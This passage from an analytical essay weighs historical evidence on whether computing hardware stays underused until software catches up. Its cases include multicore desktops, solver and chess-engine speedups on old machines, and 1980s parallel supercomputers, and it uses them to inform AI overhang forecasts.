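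Better tools would have helped with both problems, but they arrived late. Intel and Microsoft began collaborating on multicore software only in 2005, and Intel released its first set of tools for writing parallel code between 2007 and 2009, by Thompson's account. In the version of Mac OS X that Blake and colleagues tested, Apple added a system for distributing ordinary programs' tasks among cores. The Berkeley Lab article criticizes the industry for moving to parallel chips without any strategy for writing parallel software.

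Some tasks would have gained little from extra cores even with the best tools. The clearest evidence comes from Stata, a statistics program whose makers released a multicore version in 2006. Thompson reports that its median command ran 2.7 times as fast on eight cores as on one. Logistic regression, which breaks up into fairly independent calculations, ran 6.5 times as fast. ARIMA, a method for analysing data over time in which each calculation depends on earlier ones, ran only 1.2 times as fast. Because the same company had adapted both methods for the same chips, most of the difference must come from the tasks.

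Hardware sometimes limited performance as well. In Sandia's simulation of supercomputer chips, performance fell once a chip had more than eight conventional cores, and 16 cores performed barely as well as two, because the cores competed for access to memory. Cores that are idle for this reason are not evidence of software lag, since a programmer may be able to do little about it.

Many programs also had little to gain from using more cores. *Multithreading in Desktop Applications* found that the shortest 90% of the periods in which threads were active made up only about 13% of their total active time. Most of these periods were too short to be worth dividing among cores. Nearly all the time a programmer could hope to save was in a small number of long calculations, and a typical office program may have had few that anyone cared about.

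It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, but the dates in Thompson's draft give some evidence. Stata's parallel version came out in mid-2006. Wall Street traders who used Excel for simulations asked Microsoft to make it more parallel, and Microsoft did so in Office 2007. The film studio DreamWorks, which needed about twice as much computing power for each new Shrek film, began to rewrite its animation software in 2008. With help from Intel, it made the software 70% faster through parallel code and other changes. All these users badly wanted speed and had work that could be divided, yet they waited between one and four years after the first dual-core chips were announced. Where either condition was missing, programs could stay as they were indefinitely.

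Cheap and plentiful programming labour, whether human or AI, would have shortened the delays caused by old code, timing errors and missing tools. It would not have helped with ARIMA, and it could not have created demand for a faster version of Word.

### Many programs at once

Servers had far less trouble using multiple cores, because one person's request to a web server rarely depends on another's. If each request takes a core a tenth of a second, one core can answer ten requests a second and eight cores can answer 80. The code that handles each request doesn't have to change, provided that the requests don't all need the same data at the same moment. Flautner and colleagues noted that multiprocessor servers were already common in 2000 for this reason. In 2010, Blake and colleagues judged that multicore chips suited servers very well, even though the same chips were largely idle in desktop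 computers.

But each request still takes a tenth of a second, so the other seven cores don't help someone who needs an answer in a hundredth of a second. Desktop users were mostly in that position, because they were waiting for one program to do one thing. They benefited somewhat from running several programs at once, such as the virus scanner in the background, but one person can keep only so many programs busy.

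In an AI overhang, owners could put spare chips to work almost at once by running more copies of a system, because the copies would run independently, like requests to a server. Making a single system think much faster might take a long time, because programmers would have to split its work across many chips, as desktop programmers had to split a program's work across cores.

The server case is also less alarming in one respect, because servers could use extra cores so easily that their owners didn't need to wait for a breakthrough in programming. There was therefore little reason for a large stock of unusable cores to build up. Idle capacity lasted longest on desktops, where it was hard to use. People tend to find uses for plentiful, easy-to-use hardware quickly, unless the work it would do doesn't exist yet. The original overhang argument requires that exception, since it assumes that nobody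 has yet written the AI system that would run on the machines. The multicore shift has no close equivalent, because web servers were a familiar product long before 2005.

### What the mismatch cost firms

Thompson looked for the effects of the multicore shift in company accounts, treating Intel's change of plan as a natural experiment, an event that affects some firms more than others for reasons unrelated to their performance. Firms had chosen their software before 2004 for business reasons, and when multicore chips arrived, only some happened to own programs that could use several cores. If computing speed matters to productivity, those firms should have pulled ahead of the others after 2005, but not before.

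The study covers Swedish firms from 2001 to 2007, because Sweden had unusually complete accounts. A market research company had surveyed 6,600 Swedish workplaces about the types of software they used. Thompson sent a questionnaire to about 300 computer scientists asking how parallel each type was, and about a fifth replied. Each workplace's score was the simple average of the parallelism ratings for its types of software. Thompson then compared these scores with total factor productivity, which is a firm's sales divided by a weighted combination of its labour, capital and materials.

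Before 2005, firms with more and less parallel software had similar productivity, and it was growing at similar rates. After that, for each standard deviation of extra parallelism in a firm's software, productivity growth rose by an extra 0.75 percentage points a year. (A standard deviation measures the typical spread between firms, and Thompson considers it a large difference here.) By 2007, a firm one standard deviation above the average was about 1.5% more productive than an average one. Over the whole period, productivity grew 2.5 percentage points less in the third of firms with the least parallel software than in the third with the most. Because these figures compare firms with each other, they show that firms with less parallel software fell behind, but not that any firm's productivity dropped.

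As a check, Thompson pretended that the shift had happened in 2002 and found no effect, as expected if multicore chips were the cause. The result held, though the effect built up more slowly, when Thompson allowed for good and bad years in each industry. Thompson also shuffled the labels for high and low parallelism among the firms 10,000 times, and only 2.9% of the shuffles gave a difference as large as the real one. The abstract of a later version, *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), has the same main conclusion, that firms with unsuitable software benefited much less from later improvements in chips.

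Still, the evidence calls for caution. The parallelism scores rest on about 60 questionnaires, some of them incomplete. They describe the software at the time of the survey because experts in a pilot could not answer for 2004. By the time of the survey, software makers may have adapted the programs whose users cared most about speed. The scores are also plain averages, so a web browser counts as much as the database that runs the whole business. Only about 35% of the sample had accounts complete enough for the full analysis.

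Firms with more parallel software were also smaller, with lower sales and fewer IT staff. If smaller firms did better in 2005–2007 for some other reason, the estimated benefit of parallel software might be too high. Thompson's controls for size and industry reduce this risk but don't eliminate it, and a test on a single earlier year cannot rule out a change that began later.

The size of the effect is surprising, too. Thompson cites an estimate that firms spent about 4% of their revenue on IT in 2002. Getting 1.5% more output from the same inputs would be worth more than a third of that budget. Firms would have had to gain this much within about two years, when most of their new machines had only two cores and many of their old ones were still in use. The direction of the result is plausible, since slower software should make firms somewhat less productive. But the effect is probably smaller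 than estimated, or partly due to something else.

### A long lag over a modest gap

How long the lag lasted depends on the starting point. Owners of multiprocessor workstations had spare processors before 2000, and more than a decade later, in 2010, most desktop programs still could not keep a third processor busy. Ordinary buyers got their first dual-core machines in 2005, so for them the 2010 study covers only the first five years. In both cases, hardware stayed underused long after the benefits of using it were well known. Anyone who argues that large amounts of unused computing power could not persist in a competitive industry has to explain this case.

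The gap was not very large, though. An office program with a TLP of 1.2 on eight cores could have run at most about 6.7 times as fast if its work had been spread perfectly across them. At the old rate of 52% a year, processors would have delivered that speedup in about four and a half years. Few programs could have come close to a 6.7-fold gain. Stata's developers tried hard to use multiple cores, and their 2.7-fold gain on eight cores equaled less than two and a half years of progress at the old rate.

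The gap between the cores available and the cores programs used closed gradually. Developers of video encoders, statistics packages and animation software each adapted their own programs in their own time, and a breakthrough in one did little for the others. Closing the gap suddenly would have required a general method for making all the old programs parallel at once, which the industry never found. AI could differ because much AI hardware runs a few similar kinds of program, so one improvement to those programs could spread across much of that hardware.

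## Controlled experiments: better programs on fixed or older machines

Researchers test how much speed a better program adds by running old and new programs on the same machine, or new programs on an old one. Counting busy cores cannot show that speedup.

### One task on one machine

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, argued that as transistors stop shrinking, the most promising sources of extra speed are software, algorithms and chip design. Their demonstration multiplies two matrices (grids of numbers) with 4,096 rows and columns each, which a programmer can code in a few lines. To get each number in the answer, the program multiplies a row of one matrix by a column of the other, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The whole task takes 2 × 4,096³ FLOP, or about 137 billion.

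The figures below come from a teaching version of the test, presented in slides by FastCode (2024). The machine had two nine-core processors and a peak speed of 836 billion FLOP per second.

| Version of the program | Running time (seconds) | Gain over the row above | Total speedup | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 1 | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 | 0.007% |
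| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 | 0.01% |
| Loops reordered | 178 | 6.5 | 118 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3 | 385 | 0.3% |
| Work split among 18 cores | 3.04 | 18 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| Work divided into small blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 | 16,197 | 13% |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 | 23% |
| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 | 42% |

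(The slides print a gain of 1.4 for the small blocks, but the running times give 2.3.)

The job that took Python almost six hours ended up taking less than half a second. Python is slow here because another program has to interpret each instruction every time it runs. A compiler translates C into the chip's own instructions once, before the program starts.

Reordering the loops helps because the computer stores each grid row by row. The chip fetches 64 bytes at a time, and a program that works along a row uses all of them, while one that works down a column uses only eight before jumping 32,768 bytes to the next number. Working in small blocks also helps because a block fits in the chip's fast memory, where the program can use each number many times before replacing it. A vector instruction does the same arithmetic on several numbers at once.

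Of the 53,292-fold speedup, the language and compiler contributed a factor of about 59, the memory layout 15 and vector instructions 3.3. Together these changes made the program nearly 3,000 times as fast, and most of them would have helped on a single core. Using every core, which caused desktop programmers so much trouble, contributed the remaining factor of 18. The 18 cores gave the full 18-fold gain because matrix multiplication is about the easiest task to divide.

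The speedup from changing the language from Python to C varies the most. Plain C ran 18 times as fast as Python in this version of the test, and 47 times as fast according to a slide that Hennessy and Patterson showed in a lecture. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), in which a developer of a faster version of Python reran the test on an old laptop, found that C was 237 times as fast. The 3.3-fold gain in the table from switching on optimisation suggests that much depends on how good the compiler is.

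All nine programs perform the same 137 billion FLOP, so the whole gain comes from using throughput that was previously idle. The last version already runs at 42% of peak speed, so using the rest could make it at most about 2.4 times faster.

Very little of the 53,292-fold speedup was ever an overhang, though. Intel sells a library of mathematical routines that does the same multiplication in 0.41 seconds, and a Python programmer can call a library like it with one line. Anyone who multiplied large matrices for a living already used one. The test is better evidence about the many ordinary programs that nobody has tuned. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, a lecture at MIT, Leiserson (2018) lists things that programmers value more than speed, such as correctness, compatibility and ease of maintenance, and says that programmers can often gain these by giving up some speed. A scientist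 who needs the answer once should probably let Python run for six hours rather than tune the program. AI systems that write code could change that decision, but they would find much less unused capacity in neural network training, which consists largely of matrix multiplication and already runs on tuned libraries.

### Twenty years of better solvers

Matrix multiplication tests how well a program uses the chip. To measure the gains from better algorithms, we need a task that can be done in fewer operations.

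Planning software is a good case because businesses have paid for it for decades. A linear program (LP) is the problem of finding the best plan under simple limits, such as how many tables and chairs a factory should make from a fixed supply of wood and labour. In a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), some quantities must be whole numbers. An airline, for example, cannot send half an aircraft. This makes the problem far harder, because the solver has to split it into branches, such as "at most three aircraft" and "at least four", and keep splitting until it has ruled out every branch that could contain a better plan.

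Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran the best commercial solvers from around 2001 and from 2020 on the same eight-core computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. On problems that both could solve within a day, the new software was about nine times as fast for linear programs (LPs) and 50 times as fast for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs). To measure the hardware separately, they ran old software on a working Pentium III and on the modern machine, which was about 20 times as fast. The combined speedup was about 180-fold for LPs and 1,000-fold for MILPs. Averaged over 20 years, MILP software improved by about 22% a year and hardware by about 16%.

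Speedups on individual problems vary enormously around the averages, mostly because the new solver reduces the number of branches much more on some problems than on others. On one problem, the old solver on the old machine searched 16,768 branches in 268 seconds, while the new solver on the new machine needed only one branch and took a tenth of a second. On another, the number of branches fell only from 467,454 to 192,719, and the combined speedup was 57-fold, much of it probably due to the hardware.

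Of the 240 problems in the newest test set, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within 24 hours on the modern machine. The new solvers typically solved these in 104 seconds. Koch and colleagues chose not to count each one as a speedup of at least 830, because the result would depend on how long they let the old solvers run. The average speedup over the whole set is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit, and adding a customary penalty for unsolved problems can push it above 8,000.

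*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, reports larger MILP speedups of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s, from software and hardware combined. Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software* puts the historic speedup at a factor of a trillion. All of these figures could be right, but only Koch and colleagues' 50-fold speedup isolates the effect of software over a known period, on problems that both the old and new software could finish.

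Faster hardware would have helped the old solvers little. Only 14 problems took them between two and 24 hours, so a machine 12 times as fast would have let them solve only about 14 more problems within two hours. The rest required better methods, which no ordinary amount of spare computing power could have replaced.

The solvers also lagged behind some kinds of hardware. According to Koch and colleagues, old solvers gained almost nothing from extra cores until developers redesigned the software, and even then the cores helped less than one might expect. Solvers use extra cores mainly to process many branches at once, but better algorithms leave fewer branches to process. A solver running on one core did best on four of the 13 problems that took the new solvers more than half an hour. As of 2020, none of the leading solvers used graphics chips, which had been widely available for about ten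 years. This was because the chips suit dense grids of numbers, while planning problems consist mostly of zeros. Researchers have since found ways to solve LPs on graphics chips.

The figure of 50 may be a little high. Developers tune their software on the public test problems, which favours the new solvers, and one member of Koch's team worked for FICO, which sells a solver. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) raises the same concern about an earlier 21-year record of progress in linear programming, which the chief executive of another solver company had compiled. It adds that time limits in that test made the older solvers look better than they were, so the net bias is unclear.

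### Most algorithms improve less, and a few improve enormously

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas, better algorithms had brought far larger gains than faster processors, but its evidence came only from linear solvers. To check whether solvers were typical, Sherry and Thompson went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers for *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They found 113 algorithm families, each a group of algorithms that give exact solutions to the same problem.

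Sherry and Thompson calculated improvements on paper rather than timing programs. For each algorithm family, they worked out how the number of steps in the worst case grows with the size of the input, *n*. An improvement from *n*² steps to *n* log *n*, for example, is a gain of *n* ÷ log *n*, which is about 100 if *n* is 1,000 and about 50,000 if *n* is a million (using base-2 logarithms). They then compared each family's average yearly gain with the growth of processor speed.

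| Size of the input | Share of families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half the families barely improved at any size. Some had already reached the mathematical optimum, and others may have attracted little interest. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, because someone found a method whose number of steps no longer grew exponentially.

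Hardware improved smoothly, while the algorithms improved in rare, large jumps. One of the 113 problems is arranging a search tree so that the most frequently needed entries are quickest to find. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method that takes about *n*³ steps for *n* entries, and Hu and Tucker published one that takes about *n* log *n*. For a thousand entries, Hu and Tucker's method takes about 10,000 steps instead of a billion. Nobody has since reduced the growth rate further for exact solutions. An AI algorithm with a comparable history would close a huge gap within a year and then stop improving.

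An algorithm that takes fewer steps on paper isn't always faster in practice. The asymptotically fastest methods for multiplying matrices have so much overhead that, as far as Sherry and Thompson knew, nobody had ever implemented them. In the 65% of algorithm families where they could count the steps in detail, they found that overhead had generally not risen, so their results are probably sound for textbook problems with exact answers. Neural networks give approximate answers, so for AI the study is mainly a warning about which examples to generalise from. Solvers and chess have long, well-kept records of progress partly because they kept improving, and a forecaster who generalises from them will probably expect too much.

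### New solvers on a computer from 1999

Koch and colleagues ran most of their tests on a new machine. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, used a new machine too, but also ran modern software on a real computer from 1999. They tested programs that solve satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for each variable makes a logical formula true. They gathered old machines and programs from friends and colleagues, and gave every solver 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

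| | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three solvers from 1996–2003 | 37, 48 and 73 | 93, 71 and 76 |
| Three solvers from 2016–2019 | 77, 98 and 106 | 195, 190 and 188 |

(Each position in a row is the same solver.)

The three new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and the three old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Each group solved 124 if we count every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Twenty years of better software therefore helped about as much as 20 years of better hardware, and perhaps slightly more.

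The old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 problems. New hardware alone added 27 and new software alone added 41, but together they added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Part of this may come from the choice of problems, since many could be slightly too hard to solve with either improvement alone. But it also suggests that the new solvers were particularly suited to new machines. The solver that won the field's 2019 competition did best of all on the new computer but worst of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspected that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware.

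### Chess on slower machines

Chess programs have a longer history than almost any other AI software, and their strength is easy to measure. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, had a rating of about 2850 when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 30 ordinary processors and 480 special chess chips.

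In 2020, a researcher named Hippke estimated how little computing power better software would have needed to match the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Hippke had Stockfish 8, one of the strongest traditional chess programs, play about 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies of itself and older programs. Hippke simulated slower computers by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could examine, then used old speed tests to match each limit to a processor and a year. By this estimate, Stockfish 8 would reach Kasparov's level on a 100-megahertz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994. Better software could therefore have let a home computer match Kasparov three years before the supercomputer Deep Blue did.

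Hippke put the largest gap between Stockfish and the programs of the time at slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute. Hippke assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months, which makes about a hundredfold increase in ten years, so the lower end of that range fits better. One reader judged from the same graph that Stockfish could match the programs of around 2000 with roughly a thirtieth of the compute, a gap of only about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

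Hippke didn't run Stockfish on a real 486, and the test gave the program a gigabyte of memory, which hardly any 486 owner would have had. Hippke expected the extra memory to make little difference, and that may be right for chess. But in the SAT experiment, Fichte and colleagues had to reject a slightly older computer because its processor could use only 512 megabytes, too little for a modern operating system and solver together.

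For a follow-up in 2021, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke tried old software on a modern computer. The first attempt used Rebel 6, from a series of programs that had been among the best of the 1980s and 1990s. Rebel lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish, which made it impossible to say how much worse it was. Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish released about eight years apart. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021, with an uncertainty of 30 to 35. Over the same years, a good desktop processor became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. As yearly rates:

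- software: 32^(1/8) ≈ 1.54, or 54% a year;
- hardware: 8^(1/8) ≈ 1.30, or 30% a year.

Running Stockfish 3 on the eightfold faster hardware raised its rating by 189 points. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on a public ratings list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which pit versions of the program against each other and tend to exaggerate differences. Both gaps compare the versions on equal hardware, so they measure software progress alone, and the 189 points must be added to get the total. Hardware then accounts for 189 of 568 points, or 189 of 820. That is between about a quarter and a third of the progress, so Hippke's estimate of 30–50% looks too high.

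All these games were very fast, at 30 seconds or less. Hippke expected longer games to give similar results but hadn't tested them. Software gains may well look different when both programs have minutes to think, because each doubling of computing time adds fewer points, falling from about 300 at the slowest speeds to about 30 after ten or so doublings.

Whatever the exact size of the gap, chess software's large improvement on fixed hardware came mostly in small steps. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the top rating on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth about four years of normal progress. It came when the list's organisers introduced a faster computer at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3.

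### Better programs, or programs for bigger computers

Hippke ran the 2021 tests because of a question that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posed in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, which offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an answer. People write programs for the computers they have, so a modern chess program may beat an old one easily on a modern machine but have a much smaller advantage on the hardware that the old program was written for.

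Suppose an old method takes *n*² steps and a new one takes 100*n*. When *n* is 50, the old method takes 2,500 steps and the new one 5,000, so the old method is twice as fast. When *n* is 10,000, the new method is 100 times as fast. Someone who tests both only at 10,000 will report a hundredfold improvement that did not exist on the smaller problems people used to solve. Sherry and Thompson found a real case in searching for the nearest neighbour of a data point, where the improvement is 15-fold with 100 items and about 4 million-fold with 100 million.

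Christiano therefore proposed two matches. One would find how little compute a new program needs to beat an old program running on old hardware. The other would find how much compute the old program needs to beat the new one running on new hardware. If the new program could win with a hundredth of the old hardware's compute, but the old program needed 10,000 times the new hardware's compute, most of the apparent progress would be adaptation to bigger machines.

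Hippke later tested Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, against Stockfish 8. Christiano estimated from the results that a team with modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. This fifty-fold improvement over about 20 years works out to 22% a year, less than half the yearly rate between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000. But software mattered more for reaching the level that programs played at by 2015, because no affordable amount of hardware would have brought the old software up to it.

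Hippke found that the gap between Stockfish and its predecessors narrowed further on processors of the generation before the 486, since a computer that can examine only a few positions will play badly with any program. Slow hardware handicapped Leela Chess Zero, which chooses its moves with a neural network, more than Stockfish. It needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of about 3000 on simulated hardware equivalent to a 1990s Pentium.

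This evidence favours a modest estimate of how much software progress alone can improve performance on old hardware. A fiftyfold gain is still a large overhang if it arrives all at once, but measurements taken only on the newest machines would substantially overstate the gain for most older computers.

Some of the improvement may also come from computation done beforehand on larger machines. Programmers can use a large computer to play millions of games, or to work out every ending with a few pieces, and store the results in a program that runs on a small one. Christiano wanted to exclude such knowledge if producing it took more compute than people could have afforded in the old program's day. Hippke left out stored openings and endings, but Stockfish 13 contains a small trained neural network, so the 32-fold gain comes partly from training compute. Stockfish 8 is a better test because it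 has no such network.

Go shows the same thing more clearly. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's question described KataGo, a Go program with a trained neural network, as reaching the level of a strong amateur on a single core while looking almost no moves ahead. Older programs could not play that well even on large clusters. The participant credited faster hardware with making it practical to train such networks, and thought the underlying search methods had changed little. An old computer can play much better Go with a program like KataGo once someone else has paid for the training. This helps anyone who wants to run many copies cheaply, but it doesn't mean the owner of the old computer could have produced the program.

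### A neural network from 1989

One small experiment of this kind in modern AI spans more than 30 years. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from US postal codes. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it and then added methods discovered since. The original images were no longer available, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later collection to the same size and used the same number, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing.

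The rebuilt network misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, slightly fewer than LeCun's team had reported. Karpathy then changed how training measured errors and updated the parameters. He also varied the training images by shifting them a pixel or so, randomly switched off parts of the network during training so that it would not rely on any one of them, and replaced the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input. Together, these changes reduced the errors by about 60%, to 32, without new data or more computation to read each digit.

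Karpathy's best version went through the training images more than three times as often as the original, so its higher accuracy came with more compute. The result doesn't measure how much compute the new methods would save at the original accuracy. Karpathy found it hard to go much below 32 errors with the same small network and the same images. Expanding the training set to about 50,000 digits reduced the errors to about 25, and he expected further progress to require a larger network. This would make sense if later methods depend on scale, and some of the most important advances since 1989 may not help a network this small.

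Even so, the experiment is unusually good evidence that algorithms limited a neural network's performance. The additions are all simple enough that a programmer in 1989 could have coded them within a day if someone had explained them.

### Hindsight

Every experiment in this section has the same flaw. People wrote the better programs later, with the help of later machines and knowledge, so the experiments don't show that anyone could have written those programs earlier.

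Karpathy's experiment suggests how much the machines mattered. LeCun's team took about three days to train the original network on a workstation, which could therefore have completed about 120 runs in a year. Karpathy's laptop repeated the original run in about 90 seconds, so it could do 120 in three hours. Most ideas for improving a neural network fail, and a researcher who gets only 120 attempts a year will find far fewer that work. A count of the compute needed to produce the 32-error network should include all the failed experiments over 33 years that taught people what to add.

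The blog post *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* proposes a general explanation for why hardware and algorithms often improve at similar rates. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but most take too much computation to explore until hardware improves. The post therefore predicts that sequential algorithms should now improve more slowly than before, but parallel ones should not, because single-processor speed has stalled while parallel hardware has kept growing.

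The solver records loosely fit the first half of that prediction. Koch and colleagues cite earlier studies of CPLEX, a leading commercial solver, on fixed hardware. Its MILP speed rose about 12-fold between 1997 and 2002, or 64% a year, and about 4.7-fold over the following decade, or 17% a year. The slowdown came at about the time that clock speeds stopped rising. However, the studies used different test problems, and the later one understates progress because the older version of CPLEX so often ran out of time. Solver developers may also have used up the best ideas, since Koch and colleagues report that each new idea helps a smaller share of problems. Sherry and Thompson found that improvements to textbook algorithms became less frequent after the 1970s, which slowing hardware can't have caused, because processors still had decades of rapid growth ahead.

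The objection barely applies to the matrix test, because programmers already knew every technique in the table and Intel was selling the result. It is serious for Stockfish 13 and KataGo, whose networks required training that nobody in the 1990s could have paid for. The solvers probably fall in between. Their new methods are mathematical ideas that someone might have had in 2001, but developers chose among them by running thousands of test problems on faster and faster machines.

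The overhang argument needs only the claim that when a better program finally arrives, machines that already exist can run it. Hindsight is a nearly fatal objection to the stronger claim that researchers in 1994 could have had a champion-level program for home computers by trying harder. These experiments directly support the weaker claim. When Fichte and colleagues gave a computer from 1999 software written two decades later, it solved about twice as many logic problems with no change to its hardware.

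The objection does count against the idea that an overhang can keep growing while hardware stays the same. If finding better algorithms takes a lot of computing, researchers with a fixed stock of machines will eventually run short of experiments as well as ideas, however many AI systems help them think.

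## Case histories: parallel supercomputers and graphics chips

Two episodes show what happened when people had the hardware but lacked the programs, a period that experiments on old machines leave out. In the 1980s, engineers built massively parallel computers, with a thousand processors or more, but hardly any programs could use them. Twenty years later, researchers found that chips made for video games could train neural networks far faster than ordinary processors, but took several more years to exploit this.

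### A $100 challenge

In the early 1980s, computer scientists disagreed about whether machines with thousands of processors would ever be much use. Sceptics cited Amdahl's law, which limits a program to a 100-fold speedup if even 1% of it has to run in sequence.

In November 1985 Alan Karp, a scientist at IBM, heard people at a parallel computing conference discuss machines with 1,000, 4,000 and even a million processors. Nobody had yet shown a good speedup on much smaller ones. Karp offered $100 to the first person to run three different scientific programs at least 200 times as fast on a parallel machine as on a single processor by the end of 1995. The programs had to be complete and realistic, and problems that break up into independent pieces didn't count. *A look back on 30 years of the Gordon Bell Prize* (Bell, Bailey and colleagues) recounts that when a reporter asked Karp why the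 prize was so small, he replied, "Because somebody might." Gordon Bell, a computer designer then at the National Science Foundation, also doubted that anyone would win, but added a $1,000 prize for the best speedup.

The answer took about two years. John Gustafson, Gary Montry and Robert Benner of Sandia National Laboratories collected both prizes in March 1988. They had used an nCUBE machine with 1,024 processors, each with half a megabyte of memory. Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988), in *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, report these speedups:

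| Program | Same problem on one processor and on 1,024 | Problem enlarged to fill the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Waves moving past barriers | 637 | 1,020 |
| Unstable fluid flow | 519 | 1,009 |
| Bending of a beam | 502 | 1,019 |

The judges had expected the winner to reach 50 or less, as Dongarra, Karp and Kennedy, in *The Gordon Bell Awards for 1987*, admit.

In the beam program, the largest beam that fitted in one processor's memory had 2,048 elements, so each of the 1,024 processors received only two. The running time fell from four and a half hours to 32 seconds. Dividing the work perfectly would have cut it to 16 seconds. The processors spent about 11 more seconds exchanging data, three repeating calculations to avoid further exchanges, and two loading the program. By Amdahl's formula, a speedup of 502 implies a serial share of 0.1%, whereas sceptics had assumed several per cent. Careful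 programming achieved much of this. For example, the team rearranged the beam calculation so that the processors could combine their results in one exchange per step, which cut communication time by about a quarter on small problems. In the right-hand column, each processor had as much work as the single processor had before, which is the case Gustafson's law describes.

Another group of experts, from Yale, Bell Labs and Caltech, came close by running a physics program 458 times as fast on 512 processors, but its other two programs reached speedups of only 98 and 39. According to Bell and colleagues, many of the remaining entries had speedups of 2.5 to 16.

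However, a program can achieve a large speedup and still run slowly. Sandia's beam program ran at 132 million FLOP a second on all 1,024 processors, while an ocean model in the same contest ran at 450 million on a four-processor Cray supercomputer. The programs differ and the comparison ignores price, but a scientist with access to a Cray had little reason to rewrite their software for so many slow processors. One entrant raised a program's speedup from 7.2 to 16 by switching off the processors' vector circuits, which made the program take almost 100 times as long.

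### Why many of the makers failed

Thinking Machines, the best-known maker of massively parallel computers, filed for bankruptcy in August 1994. Co-founder Daniel Hillis had designed its Connection Machine for AI, on the theory that a computer should handle many pieces of information in parallel, as a brain does. The first model, the CM-1 of 1985, had about 64,000 simple processors that all carried out the same instruction at once.

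Taubes (1995) reports in *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* that the company's first computer, the CM-1, cost $5 million and could not run Fortran, the standard language of scientific programming. It also lacked circuits for decimal arithmetic. The company sold seven, most of them with subsidies from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The CM-2 corrected both faults in 1986, but scientists still had to learn new programming techniques for it, and they already knew how to program a Cray. Many early customers did most of their computing on the CM-2's added arithmetic chips and ignored its 64,000 small processors.

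Software companies could have solved this problem for their customers, but most didn't write software for massively parallel processing (MPP) machines. HPCC Week's *Why commercial MPP may be a market and technical MPP is not* (1994), a letter from Gordon Bell, explains that there were few machines to sell to, adapting a program was hard, and the gain in speed was often small. Each scientific program also needed its own conversion. With little software available, few customers bought the machines, which gave software companies even less reason to write more.

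Databases were the exception. Like web servers, they handle many separate requests, and a few packages served the whole market. Bell noted that parallel database machines had been on sale for about a decade and earned as much as the entire scientific market. A company that adapted one package could sell it to thousands of customers who never had to think about parallel programming.

While the makers waited for software, ordinary chips caught up. Rivals began building supercomputers from smaller numbers of cheap, standard microprocessors that could work with existing software. Standard processors were then improving by 52% a year, so three years after a custom chip appeared, it had to compete with standard chips 3.5 times as fast as those on sale at its launch.

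Poor management also did a lot of damage. Taubes describes Thinking Machines losing 18 months to internal arguments, refusing mergers and signing a $6-million-a-year lease. *Is Parallel Processing Dead?* attributes the failure of Kendall Square Research, another maker, to mediocre custom hardware and bad marketing. These failures are weak evidence about how long software takes to arrive, since better-run companies might have lasted until it did.

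Parallel computing itself survived. By 1997, about 12 years after the CM-1, Sandia had the world's fastest computer. *TFLOPS performance* describes it as having more than 9,200 standard Intel Pentium Pro processors. Scientists still had to convert much of their code by hand, because High Performance Fortran, a language meant to make parallel programming easier, failed to attract a broad user community.

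### Graphics chips and CUDA

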